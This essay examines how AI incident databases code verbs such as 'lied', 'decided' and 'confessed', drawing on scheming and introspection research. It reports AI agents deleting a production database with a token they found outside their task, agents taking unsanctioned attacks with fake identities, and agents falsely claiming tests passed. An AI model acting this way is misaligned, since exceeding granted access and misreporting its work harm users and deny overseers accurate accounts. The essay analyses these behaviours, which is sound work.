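# How AI incident coders handle words like "lied", "decided" and "panicked"

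## Incident reports, coders and verbs that imply a mind

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system did harm or came close to it, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a court receiving a brief full of invented citations, or a coding tool wiping a customer's files. Engineers, researchers and governments use these databases to see which failures recur and whether they are becoming more frequent. The people who run them rarely have access to the AI systems, so they work from accounts by others, mostly journalists and users, who often describe an AI system as they would a person. They may write that a chatbot lied, or that an agent decided to skip an instruction, then panicked, then confessed.

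An incident coder has to turn a report into an entry that readers can compare with thousands of others, and verbs like "lied" make this harder. "Lied" implies both that the system made a false statement and that it intended to deceive. A coder who copies the word into the database accepts both claims, perhaps based on a single headline, but removing the word may also remove the record of the false statement.

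The word "incident" doesn't imply anything about intent. In the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), the director of the AI Incident Database, recalls that early candidates for the project's name included "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions". None of these would have covered harm that someone intended.

### From the event to the published count

An event becomes a statistic in stages. First, someone writes a *report*, a source document such as a news article, a social media post or a company's statement. The database then adds an *incident record*, its own entry for the event, based on one or more reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. A *coder*, either a person or a language model, turns the reports into the record's text, categories or scores. The coder follows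 a *codebook*, which is an editorial guide for people or a classification prompt for a model. Finally, someone counts the records that share a category, and the total appears in a chart, a paper or a newspaper.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news articles, court filings and other public documents and produces a short written record of each event. Anyone can submit a report through a web form. The database lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents. In their codebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the source's wording in the stored report and to write the record's title and description themselves, the description in about 500 characters. If a newspaper printed "lied", the word therefore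 stays in the stored report, and only the record's title and description show how the editor handled it.

A source headline and the editors' title for the same event can differ a good deal. On the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, one source headline focuses on a former police officer's mistress and the thousands of messages he sent her. The editors' title omits both and names the licence-plate reader system he reportedly used to track her.

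Once editors finish a record, annotators add categories to it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two such efforts. Annotators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classify the harm. Those who apply the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy record what the system was for, how it worked and which technical fault caused the failure, and they mark each answer as known or potential. At that time, each effort had covered roughly 200 of more than 750 incidents. Better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the harm annotators but did not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues think this is partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience to the same text.

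The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. It rates the risk, cause and severity of 1,600 incidents and charts trends, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The main reason for automating is that reports may soon arrive faster than people can sort them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check against human experts. Two reviewers coded ten incidents under the tracker's five taxonomies, one of which covers whether the harm was intentional, and the team compared eight models' answers with those the reviewers had agreed on. The models work from the raw reports rather than the editors' records, so a journalist's "lied" can reach the tracker's model even where an editor had removed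 it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor takes in news articles and produces labelled summaries of events that caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could have ("hazards"). Language models do all the coding. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model filters out unrelated events and a larger one classifies the rest. The same two models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and details of the harm from three articles, which the OECD chooses based on their outlets' reputations.

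Three articles provide little evidence for choosing a verb. If all three repeat one executive's remark that the system "panicked", the model that writes the summary has no other account to compare it with. The summary is also written the day the entry is published, so a company's later account of the fault doesn't change it. Entries on the live site include a machine-written justification of the label. The one the OECD shows for job cuts at the airline Qantas starts from what the article "explicitly states", so it uses the article's wording as evidence.

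Finally, the Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on X in which users show their exchanges with AI systems, and produces a scored list of incidents and a running count. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with British government funding. The Observatory mainly looks for *scheming*, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also records milder behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it.

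The observatory's software first runs a keyword search for posts that mention AI, include an image or a link to a chat, and contain either a term that suggests scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. A cheap language model discards the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one extracts the text from the screenshots and scores each remaining post from 0 to 9, and posts that score 5 or more go forward. The software then merges posts about the same event, with a manual review of the most widely shared ones. Between October 2025 and March 2026, this process reduced about 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. Wording therefore matters before any coder sees a post, because the keyword search excludes posts that describe a failure without suggesting scheming or expressing alarm.

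Incident records are eventually used to track trends. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of coverage. The press also receives the observatory's totals. In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) gave a figure of more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Its opening sentence described AI systems "lying and ignoring instructions", so the verb was back in the news alongside the incident count, however the coders had handled it.

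### What the verbs claim

An *intentional verb* implies belief, aim, choice or feeling. These verbs differ in what they imply beyond the event itself, so a coder who wants to check one needs to know what it implies.

| Claim | Examples | What the verb adds to the observable event |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | knew, realised, recognised | The system had the relevant fact at the time |
| Choice | decided, refused, ignored | More than one course was open and the system settled on one |
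| Communication with intent | lied, admitted, confessed | The words served to shape what a listener believed, or to own up |
| Emotion | panicked, got frustrated | A feeling drove the behaviour |

"Deleted" and "stated" don't imply a mind. A scheduled script can delete old files without deciding to, and a departures board can state the wrong time for a train without lying. Coders can check server logs to see whether a system deleted a file, and a genuine screenshot to see whether it stated something, but logs don't record whether it panicked.

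Many verbs make more than one claim. "Lied" implies that the speaker knew the statement was false, since a speaker who believes a falsehood is only mistaken. "Ignored the instruction" implies that the instruction registered, while "did not follow the instruction" leaves that open. "Admitted" is the trickiest, because it also implies that whatever follows it is true. In "the chatbot admitted that it had lied", the reader gets an accusation and what sounds like proof of it, although the screen showed only one piece of text following another.

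Adverbs can also imply a mind. One of the observatory's records describes a coding tool that was supposed to be read-only but, in the summary's words, "deliberately escalated permissions". Without the adverb, the phrase describes something a log could confirm. According to the record, the tool also recognised the restriction in its chain of thought, the working text a model generates before it acts. The coder therefore had more evidence than a user's word, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues themselves warn that such text may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

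Some words don't fit neatly into any one class. AI developers use "refused" as a technical term for a reply that declines a request, without implying that the model chose to decline. They use "hallucinated" to mean that a model generated false content as if it were fact, though the word sounds like a state of mind. A coder has to work out how the writer was using the word.

### Three treatments of one sentence

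A coder can handle the invented one-sentence report "The chatbot lied about having sent the email" in three ways.

*Translating* means replacing the intentional verb with a description of what the system did or of what caused it. The first kind, a *behavioural description*, covers observable actions and outputs but not their cause. For example, "The chatbot stated that it had sent the email. It had not sent it" reports the false statement without implying a mind.

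The second kind includes "The chatbot hallucinated a sent email" and "The mail program returned an error, which the chatbot misread as a success." These are *mechanism claims*, statements about what produced the behaviour. Coders may choose them because they sound more sober than "lied", but they need evidence just as much. The invented report contains no error message, so it doesn't support the second example. A coder who replaces "lied" with "hallucinated" swaps one unsupported explanation for another, and also rules out the possibility that the false statement served some purpose.

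*Discarding* means leaving everything the verb claimed out of the record's text and categories. The record might read "A chatbot failed to send an email", under the heading "system failure". This is true, but it omits the user's complaint, which was about being told something false. A researcher who later searches the database for false statements by chatbots would find the translated record but not this one.

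*Letting the verb stand* means repeating it in the record or counting it as evidence of goal-directedness. The coder may copy the user's sentence, or may write a neutral summary but still tick a box marked "deception", or add a point to a score, because the user wrote "lied". The second case is harder to spot because the verb affects the coding without appearing in the record.

In that case, the coder accepts a claim about *goal-directed behaviour*, which would change in predictable ways if it stopped serving some outcome. If the chatbot falsely confirmed emails when the user was pressing for confirmation, but correctly reported the failure when nobody was pressing, that pattern would suggest that the false statement served to end the pressure. The invented sentence contains only one user's verdict on one exchange, which is not enough to show a pattern.

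The treatments apply separately to each part of a record and each stage of the chain. An editor may translate the verb in the description while a language model, working from the original article, lets it stand in a category, leaving the database with two interpretations of the same verb.

### Many incidents or almost none

Suppose 100 such reports arrive from 100 users, each with that sentence and a screenshot. A researcher wants to know how many are *deception-like incidents*, meaning incidents coded as involving false statements or concealment that appear to serve a goal of the system. The count depends on how coders treat the user's verb, even though the chatbots' behavior is the same. If coders accept the verb, the count is 100. If they discard it, the count is zero and the database gains 100 system failures. If they translate it, they record a false statement in all 100 cases but count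 only those where the screenshot shows something, apart from the verb, that points to a goal, which might be four.

Real databases are harder to compare because they differ in more than how they handle verbs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their own collection. They blame its reliance on news, because journalists favour novelty, human interest and measurable harm, while most cases in the collection are technical and minor. That probably explains much of the gap. But the AI Incident Database also admits only events with harm or near harm, so it would normally exclude a false confirmation that nobody relied on, however the editor treated the word "lied".

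*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, warns that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too heavily on anecdote. An incident count based on users' verbs would be open to both criticisms. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a different objective from the user's, or may have processed the instruction badly. They call separating scheming from malfunction perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data.

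They still want the small cases on file because a rise in minor events may warn of a serious one, which is why aviation authorities collect near misses. A coder who files every false confirmation as a software fault removes that warning, and readers who see only the published count cannot tell that it is missing.

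## Finding out who used the verb

A coder who sees "lied" in a news article first needs to find out whose word it is. The journalist may have chosen it, or taken it from a user, a company, an earlier database entry or the chatbot's own output. These sources had access to different evidence, and some had almost none.

Quotation marks and phrases like "according to" usually show who used the verb. If they don't, the coder can follow the article's links back to the earliest account and look for the verb there. If the earliest account doesn't contain it, someone added it later. Tracing also keeps a coder from mistaking repetition for confirmation, as when twelve articles say that an agent "confessed" but all of them rely on one user's post.

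### What each speaker could have seen

Journalists usually reconstruct an incident afterwards by talking to the user, looking at screenshots and asking the company for a statement. They seldom see logs. Unless a journalist tested the system themselves, their use of "lied" is no more reliable than its source. Headlines deserve extra suspicion because someone other than the reporter often writes them.

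Users know what they typed, what appeared on the screen and what damage followed. Users of a coding agent, which carries out programming tasks by running commands, may also have a list of those commands. A user can therefore report "it told me the files were safe" more reliably than "it knew they weren't". Users also have a stake in the story, particularly if their own customers want to know who lost the data.

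The company that built or runs the system usually has the most information about an incident. It may hold the logs and the hidden instructions, and it can repeat the task to see whether the behaviour recurs. It also has a reputation to protect, though companies don't always choose mild words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated several cybersecurity incidents and attributed them to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It defined recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. "Reckless" implies a mind about as strongly as "lied" does, but here the coder has a definition of the word and knows that Anthropic investigated before using it.

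Coders can't verify every verb from logs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took "unsanctioned" action on the live internet against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Because "unsanctioned" is about permission, AISI could check it against the rules of its own test, but "understood" was harder to check. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reported that AISI wrote that it "cannot yet be certain when the agent understood" what it was doing.

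Earlier coders saw only the reports, and their summaries can mix several speakers' claims. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in its incidents monitor, says that an agent "mistakenly" deleted a database after "misinterpreting a routine task", and justifies its label by referring to the agent's "autonomous decision". The entry doesn't indicate where these three descriptions came from, so a coder who uses it as a source has to go back to the articles behind it.

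### How often news writers use such verbs

Mackiewicz, Aune and colleagues searched a large collection of English-language news for mental verbs, such as "needs" and "knows", with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject. They found that such pairings were infrequent and that many didn't treat the system as a person. "AI needs a lot of data" is much like "the car needs petrol", and "AI needs regulating" means that people should regulate it. They concluded that anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something that isn't human, comes in degrees and depends on context. A coder therefore can't find the doubtful claims by searching for a list of verbs.

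Shardlow and colleagues (2025) counted differently and got a much higher figure. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, they annotated news articles and one year of research abstracts from a leading language-technology conference. They found some anthropomorphic description of AI in 88% of the news articles and 74% of the abstracts. Using a classifier trained on these annotations, they also found that the degree of anthropomorphism in older abstracts had risen over time at every venue they examined.

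The two results are compatible. An article counts toward the 88% if it contains even one anthropomorphic description of any kind, while the verb study examined how often particular words occur together and what they mean when they do. Neither study sampled incident reports, where "lied" and "panicked" are probably more common than in coverage of product launches or company earnings. Nearly every article will contain some anthropomorphic language, so coders can learn little about the event from its presence.

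### Whether the wording shifts blame

Some critics want these verbs kept out of official documents, no matter who used them first, because they draw attention away from the people responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that saying a system "decided" blurs who is responsible, while saying that a company set up, tested and released the model knowing its limits keeps the responsibility clear. It proposes that laws reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. Glessmer (2026) passes on similar advice from other researchers, who would rewrite "ChatGPT assisted students" as "the students used ChatGPT".

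This objection depends partly on how readers respond to wording, which experimenters have tested. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the AI as an agent that "tried" to give accurate advice based on "what it knew" and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other described it as a tool that a company had created. The tool drew on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

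Of the 157 students recruited, 122 finished the survey and remembered the story well enough to be included. Their average responsibility ratings hardly differed between the two versions. The AI scored 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the tool version, and the company scored 72.1 and 69.3. The company was therefore held slightly more responsible when the AI was the agent, which is the opposite of what the objection implies.

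Petersen and Almor point out that averages describe these data badly, because many answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100. They therefore used a regression method suited to ranked answers and included each participant's self-rated experience with AI. In that analysis, participants with little experience assigned the AI more responsibility in the agent version, but experienced participants did not (p = 0.032). Participants also assigned the company less responsibility in the agent version (p = 0.036), especially if they were experienced with AI.

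These results are modest and come from one story and one university. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a single verb, because the tool version removes both "knew" and "error" and mentions the company's data. Experience mattered far more than wording. The least experienced quarter of participants gave the AI an average of 59.6, and the most experienced quarter gave it 33.8.

Other work is consistent with the regression. *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen's 2025 doctoral dissertation, found that agentive wording can raise an AI's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment that sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and hobbies. Participants who perceived a more human-like mind in the AI tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they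 tended to give the company less. However, giving an AI these personal details is very different from using one verb in a database entry.

The accountability objection would stand even if wording had no effect on readers, because a record that omits the company is incomplete. But plain wording can leave things out too. In its summary of the PocketOS case, the OECD says that the agent "mistakenly deleted" a database, but omits that the agent first found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Following the advice to make people the subject can also produce a false sentence. For example, "PocketOS used an agent to delete its database" would falsely imply that someone had asked for the deletion.

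*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents in an AISI exercise tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI called this "potentially deceptive". Recording it as an "error during security testing" would avoid implying that the agents had minds, but readers would not learn about the fake identities. A better record would avoid both problems by stating what the system did, who had given it access, and who had set it running.

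### The PocketOS "confession"

Verbs that come from the system itself are the hardest to trace, because an article may present them as testimony. The deletion at PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses, is an example.

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it. The next day the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The word "confessed" therefore came from a user, before any journalist had covered the story.

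gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) gives the fullest retelling. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when its login details failed to match. It found a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. PocketOS did not know that the token also allowed deletions at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, and Railway required no confirmation. gu-log prints the request, which is good evidence for the verb "deleted".

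Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. gu-log quotes the reply at length but not the question, whose wording matters because "What happened?" and "Why did you break my rules?" invite different answers. The reply opens with a rule in capital letters that forbids guessing, followed by a statement that the agent had guessed. According to the reply, the agent also hadn't checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume and hadn't read Railway's documentation. The reply quotes a second rule, against destructive commands, and includes the sentences "I decided to do it on my own" and "I violated every principle I was given".

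A coder can check most of the reply's claims separately. The conversation would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and the command list would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But no log could directly confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, because that is a claim about what the agent believed at the time. "Decided" raises a similar problem because it is a claim about how the action came about.

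Some of the wording in the reply may have come from the agent's instructions. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that the capitalised lines were apparently instructions the agent had received, so "guessed" may echo a rule that a person had written. "Violated" is also open to question, because the second rule prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and the deletion didn't involve git. According to the reply, deleting a volume is far worse than anything the rule lists. That is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose, but writing "the agent admitted breaking every safety rule" in a record would present that interpretation as fact.

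gu-log's own commentary goes further and concludes from the reply that the agent understood the rules and knew it shouldn't run destructive operations. The reply shows only that the text of the rules was available when the agent wrote the reply. Whether the rules had any influence on the agent nine seconds or nine minutes earlier is a separate question.

Journalists then added verbs of their own. The headline of *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) uses "apologized" for the agent's reply, which contains no apology. The closest it comes is the remark that it should have asked first. Futurism wrote that the AI "admitted under duress" that it hadn't verified anything, but the text it was describing shows no duress.

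Other writers were more careful. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. Gizmodo's writer argued that a chatbot can't confess to anything, and asked why anyone would trust it to assign blame after just watching it take part in a serious mistake. Someone posted the opening of Crane's account on a FreeBSD forum, where users disagreed about the word "confess". One compared the reply to a confession from a tarot deck. Another thought "confess" was accurate enough for a program that had listed the rules it broke, provided readers took "decided" in an algorithmic sense.

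That second view has some merit, since "confession" can describe a kind of text, much as "apology" can describe a form letter. A coder who uses "confession" that way should say so, because most readers will assume a confession is evidence of guilt.

Later headlines follow the same pattern. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and the headline quotes the agent and says it apologised. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* includes the model's reply, "Sorry, typo". "Typo" is a claim about mechanism, even though it sounds humbler than "I decided", and a coder needs the actual command to check it.

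### How reliably models explain their own actions

People sometimes explain themselves with plausible reasons that were not the real ones, while believing what they say. This is called *confabulation*. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that patients with certain brain lesions do this, as do healthy people when psychologists ask them to justify a preference. It suggests that language models may do something similar in structure, producing plausible-sounding text without access to the causes it describes.

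*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, makes the stronger claim that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. It also mentions that sycophancy, the tendency to produce what the user seems to want, can lead to coherent but misleading explanations. This possibility matters for PocketOS, where the person asking for an explanation had just lost his company's data.

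Experiments suggest that "lack access" is too strong. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, forced a random word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model correctly replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey inserted a pattern representing "bread" into the model's internal activity at a point before the forced answer, the model often claimed that it had said the word on purpose and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Inserting the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect.

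So the model's answer to "did you mean to?" depended partly on its earlier internal state, but it invented the explanation it gave. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the two best models noticed an inserted concept only about 20% of the time under the best settings, and he describes the ability as highly unreliable. "I decided to do it on my own" could therefore have some connection to what went on inside the agent, but nobody can tell from the sentence whether it does.

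Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by their usefulness. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with an explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

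(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation has added 6 of a possible 30 points, a score of 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

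But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

Anyone who read only the first answer would have found the explanation sensible, and a coder who has only one confession is in the same position. The experiment also tested single judgements, which are much simpler than an agent's long series of commands. All these models are older than Claude Opus 5, the model in the "typo" case. Newer models may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models they tested.

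Unlike a confession, text that a model generates before it acts can't be a response to an accusation, but it isn't a direct record of what caused the action either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer was often readable from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push a model towards a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes contained invented facts that supported the answer, and sometimes contained reasons that didn't lead to it. A reasoning log that contains "I know this is forbidden" is better evidence than the same words written after the event, but it still needs support from what the agent did.

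### How much weight each speaker's verb can carry

The weights below apply to what a verb implies about knowledge, choice or feeling. A speaker who is a weak source on these may still be an excellent witness to the event.

| Speaker | Access to evidence | Weight a coder can give the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Interviews, screenshots and statements; rarely logs | No more than the source behind it, and none if that source doesn't support it |
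| User | Their own requests, the outputs and the damage; sometimes a list of commands | Low, unless the user supplies commands or repeated examples that support it |
| Company or testing body | Often logs, hidden instructions and repeat runs | Potentially the highest, if it publishes the evidence and defines the word; less if it has a stake and gives only a conclusion |
| The system's own output | The text of its session, plus limited and unreliable access to its internal states | Low by itself; useful as a list of claims to check against the logs |
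| Earlier coder's summary | Only the reports that the coder read | None of its own; trace the verb to the original speaker |

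## What evidence would justify the verb

Once a coder knows who chose the word "lied", the next step is to compare the evidence with its definition. Philosophers disagree about parts of this definition, but they have broken it into conditions that a coder can check one at a time.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

Mahon gives the traditional definition in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. Someone who tries to mislead a rival by saying a shop is open, when they think it's closed, has lied even if the shop turns out to be open. A false statement is the part of an incident that coders can most often confirm, but it doesn't settle whether anyone lied.

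Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Their usual example is a student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat, although he knows that the dean knows he did. He can't expect to fool the dean, but most people would still call it a lie. The question of whether a lie requires an intention to deceive also comes up when a coding agent reports success while the error message is still on the user's screen.

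Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, and it can be done with true statements. Suppose a user asks whether the tests passed, and the agent replies that the last full run had no failures, without mentioning that the run was a week ago. A coder who looks only for false statements will miss that case.

A third possibility is that the system is indifferent to the truth. In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that this description fits language models better than lying does. But calling a system indifferent also requires evidence. If an agent says "all tests passed" equally often whether they passed or failed, its reports don't depend on the results, but a single false report can't establish this.

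### Tests in place of belief and intention

A coder can't observe belief or intention, even in people. Functional definitions replace them with conditions on behaviour.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe a false claim that the system itself doesn't believe. Under the paper's definition, a system believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

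Their test for intention compares payoffs. Say an agent can report "the tests passed" (*a*) or "the tests did not run" (*b*), and *X* is whether the user approves the work. In simplified form, the agent chooses *a* for its effect on *X* if both of these hold:

payoff(*a*) > payoff(*b*)

payoff(*b*, with *X* fixed as *a* would have made it) ≥ payoff(*a*)

Suppose approval is worth 10 points, and the user approves 90% of the time after the false report *a* but only 20% of the time after the honest report *b*. Then *a* earns the agent 9 points on average and *b* earns 2. Now suppose the user will approve 90% of the time whatever the agent reports. Then *b* also earns 9, so *a* no longer has an advantage. If the agent still prefers *a*, something other than the difference in approval explains the choice.

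*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception more loosely, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. It leaves open whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals and looks for regular patterns of behaviour. One of its main examples is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Cicero made promises to other players and then broke them.

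Both definitions are hard to apply to an incident. Ward and colleagues' definition requires a payoff, but nobody can look up what a deployed language model is trying to maximise, so an investigator has to propose something, such as finishing the task. The definition from Park and colleagues requires a pattern, while an incident report usually covers a single event. It also arguably covers an orchid that attracts male insects by resembling a female one, so "deception" in this sense has little to do with a mind.

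Some definitions that look functional still depend on intention. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures scheming by counting "covert actions", defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". To judge what was deliberate, OpenAI relied mostly on the models' written reasoning, and acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

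### What "decided" and "panicked" require

In functional terms, a system decided something only if its choice depended on some difference between its options. A log can show the system comparing options, and replays can show whether changing a relevant consideration changes the choice.

AISI's August report on the July hacking exercise includes a diagram that, according to the programmer Simon Willison, has a panel headed "Agent decided to supply-chain attack a mistaken target". A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target will later download. AISI had the agent's full log, so it was in a better position than most to write "decided". But a coder still has to ask what the agent decided to do, because deciding to attack the project doesn't imply deciding to harm a stranger.

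*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examined the written reasoning of several models in simulated runs where the model went ahead with an attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of those runs included reasoning in which the model considered harm to real people or systems. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 listed evidence for and against the idea that the exercise's designers had intended the attack route, which is good evidence that it made a choice. In runs with no such reasoning, the log doesn't support "decided to harm real people".

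Coders need to take the same care with "refused". When Opus 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as out of scope or harmful. When Claude Mythos 5 didn't complete one, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as the test that blocks automated sign-ups on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A record that both models "refused to attack" would be wrong about Mythos 5, which might well have attacked if signing up had been easier.

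To use "panicked" in a functional sense, a coder would need to find a threat or time pressure in the agent's input, followed by a change such as fewer checks or more drastic commands. The change would also have to disappear in replays without the pressure. These findings would be evidence only that pressure degraded the agent's performance, but most readers take "panicked" to describe a feeling, which these tests don't measure. The coder could instead write "made more errors after the user set a deadline", which covers what the evidence supports.

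### The dispute over mental vocabulary

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the best-known defence of using words like "wants" and "believes" for machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he wrote that we can predict what something will do from physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in the third way. Someone playing a chess program, for example, can best predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the undefended bishop.

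Dennett's test justifies these verbs less often than it seems to, because it requires prediction. Incident reports are written afterwards, when coders can find a suitable desire for almost any outcome. They can say the PocketOS agent deleted a database because it wanted to finish the task, but if it had stopped to ask, they could have said it wanted to be careful, and neither explanation would have predicted what it did.

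In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepts "knows" and "believes" as everyday shorthand, but warns that they mislead when people forget that a language model works by producing likely continuations of text. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, a chatbot may say something false because it is making things up, because its training data was wrong or out of date, or because it is playing a character who deceives. Asking the same question many times can help to distinguish these cases, since invented answers tend to vary.

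Role play describes the PocketOS "confession" well. A contrite employee would write much the same thing, and the agent could produce it without remembering any guilt. It is less useful for describing the fake identities in AISI's exercise, because a maintainer who receives an email from a person who doesn't exist is equally misled whether the sender is a deceiver or is playing one. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that role-played behaviour can do real harm.

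*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, compares scheming research with the ape-language studies. It argues that many scheming studies lack control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and that mental vocabulary then makes weak results sound strong. If a model misbehaves after being prompted to pursue a goal at all costs, the researchers need to know what it does without that instruction.

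Defenders of functional definitions reply that they make no claim about inner experience. They use "the system deceived the user" to mean only that the system's behaviour met certain conditions, much as people say "the thermostat detected a drop in temperature" without meaning that it felt cold. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only conscious beings can deceive, but it doesn't answer Summerfield and colleagues, who mainly want better evidence. Applying a functional definition requires the comparisons that they find missing.

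The two sides should agree on most incident reports, because a user's post that says "it lied" doesn't meet a functional definition and has no control condition. They would disagree only after someone has run a controlled comparison and found a pattern. One side would then write "lied", and the other would write "gave false reports more often when completion depended on them". I expect most coders to prefer the longer version, because a reader of "lied" can't tell which definition the coder had in mind.

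### One false report at three levels of evidence

OpenAI lists pretending to have finished a task among the most common failures of deployed models and calls it a simple form of deception. Whether an incident coder should agree depends on the evidence. In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent to repair a payment module and run its 42 automated tests. The agent replies that all 42 passed, but the tests never ran, and the user finds out when the module fails.

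Suppose a user posts "My agent lied to me about the tests" with a screenshot of the agent's reply. The screenshot supports "stated" or "reported". Only the user's word supports the claim that the tests never ran, so the record might read: "The agent reported that all 42 tests had passed. According to the user, none had run." The user could be wrong, for example if the agent ran the tests in another copy of the code.

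The full log shows that the agent entered the test command, and that the test program stopped because a component was missing and returned an error stating that no tests had run. In its next message, the agent claimed that 42 tests had passed. This supports "misreported", and the coder can add that the agent had received the error before making the claim.

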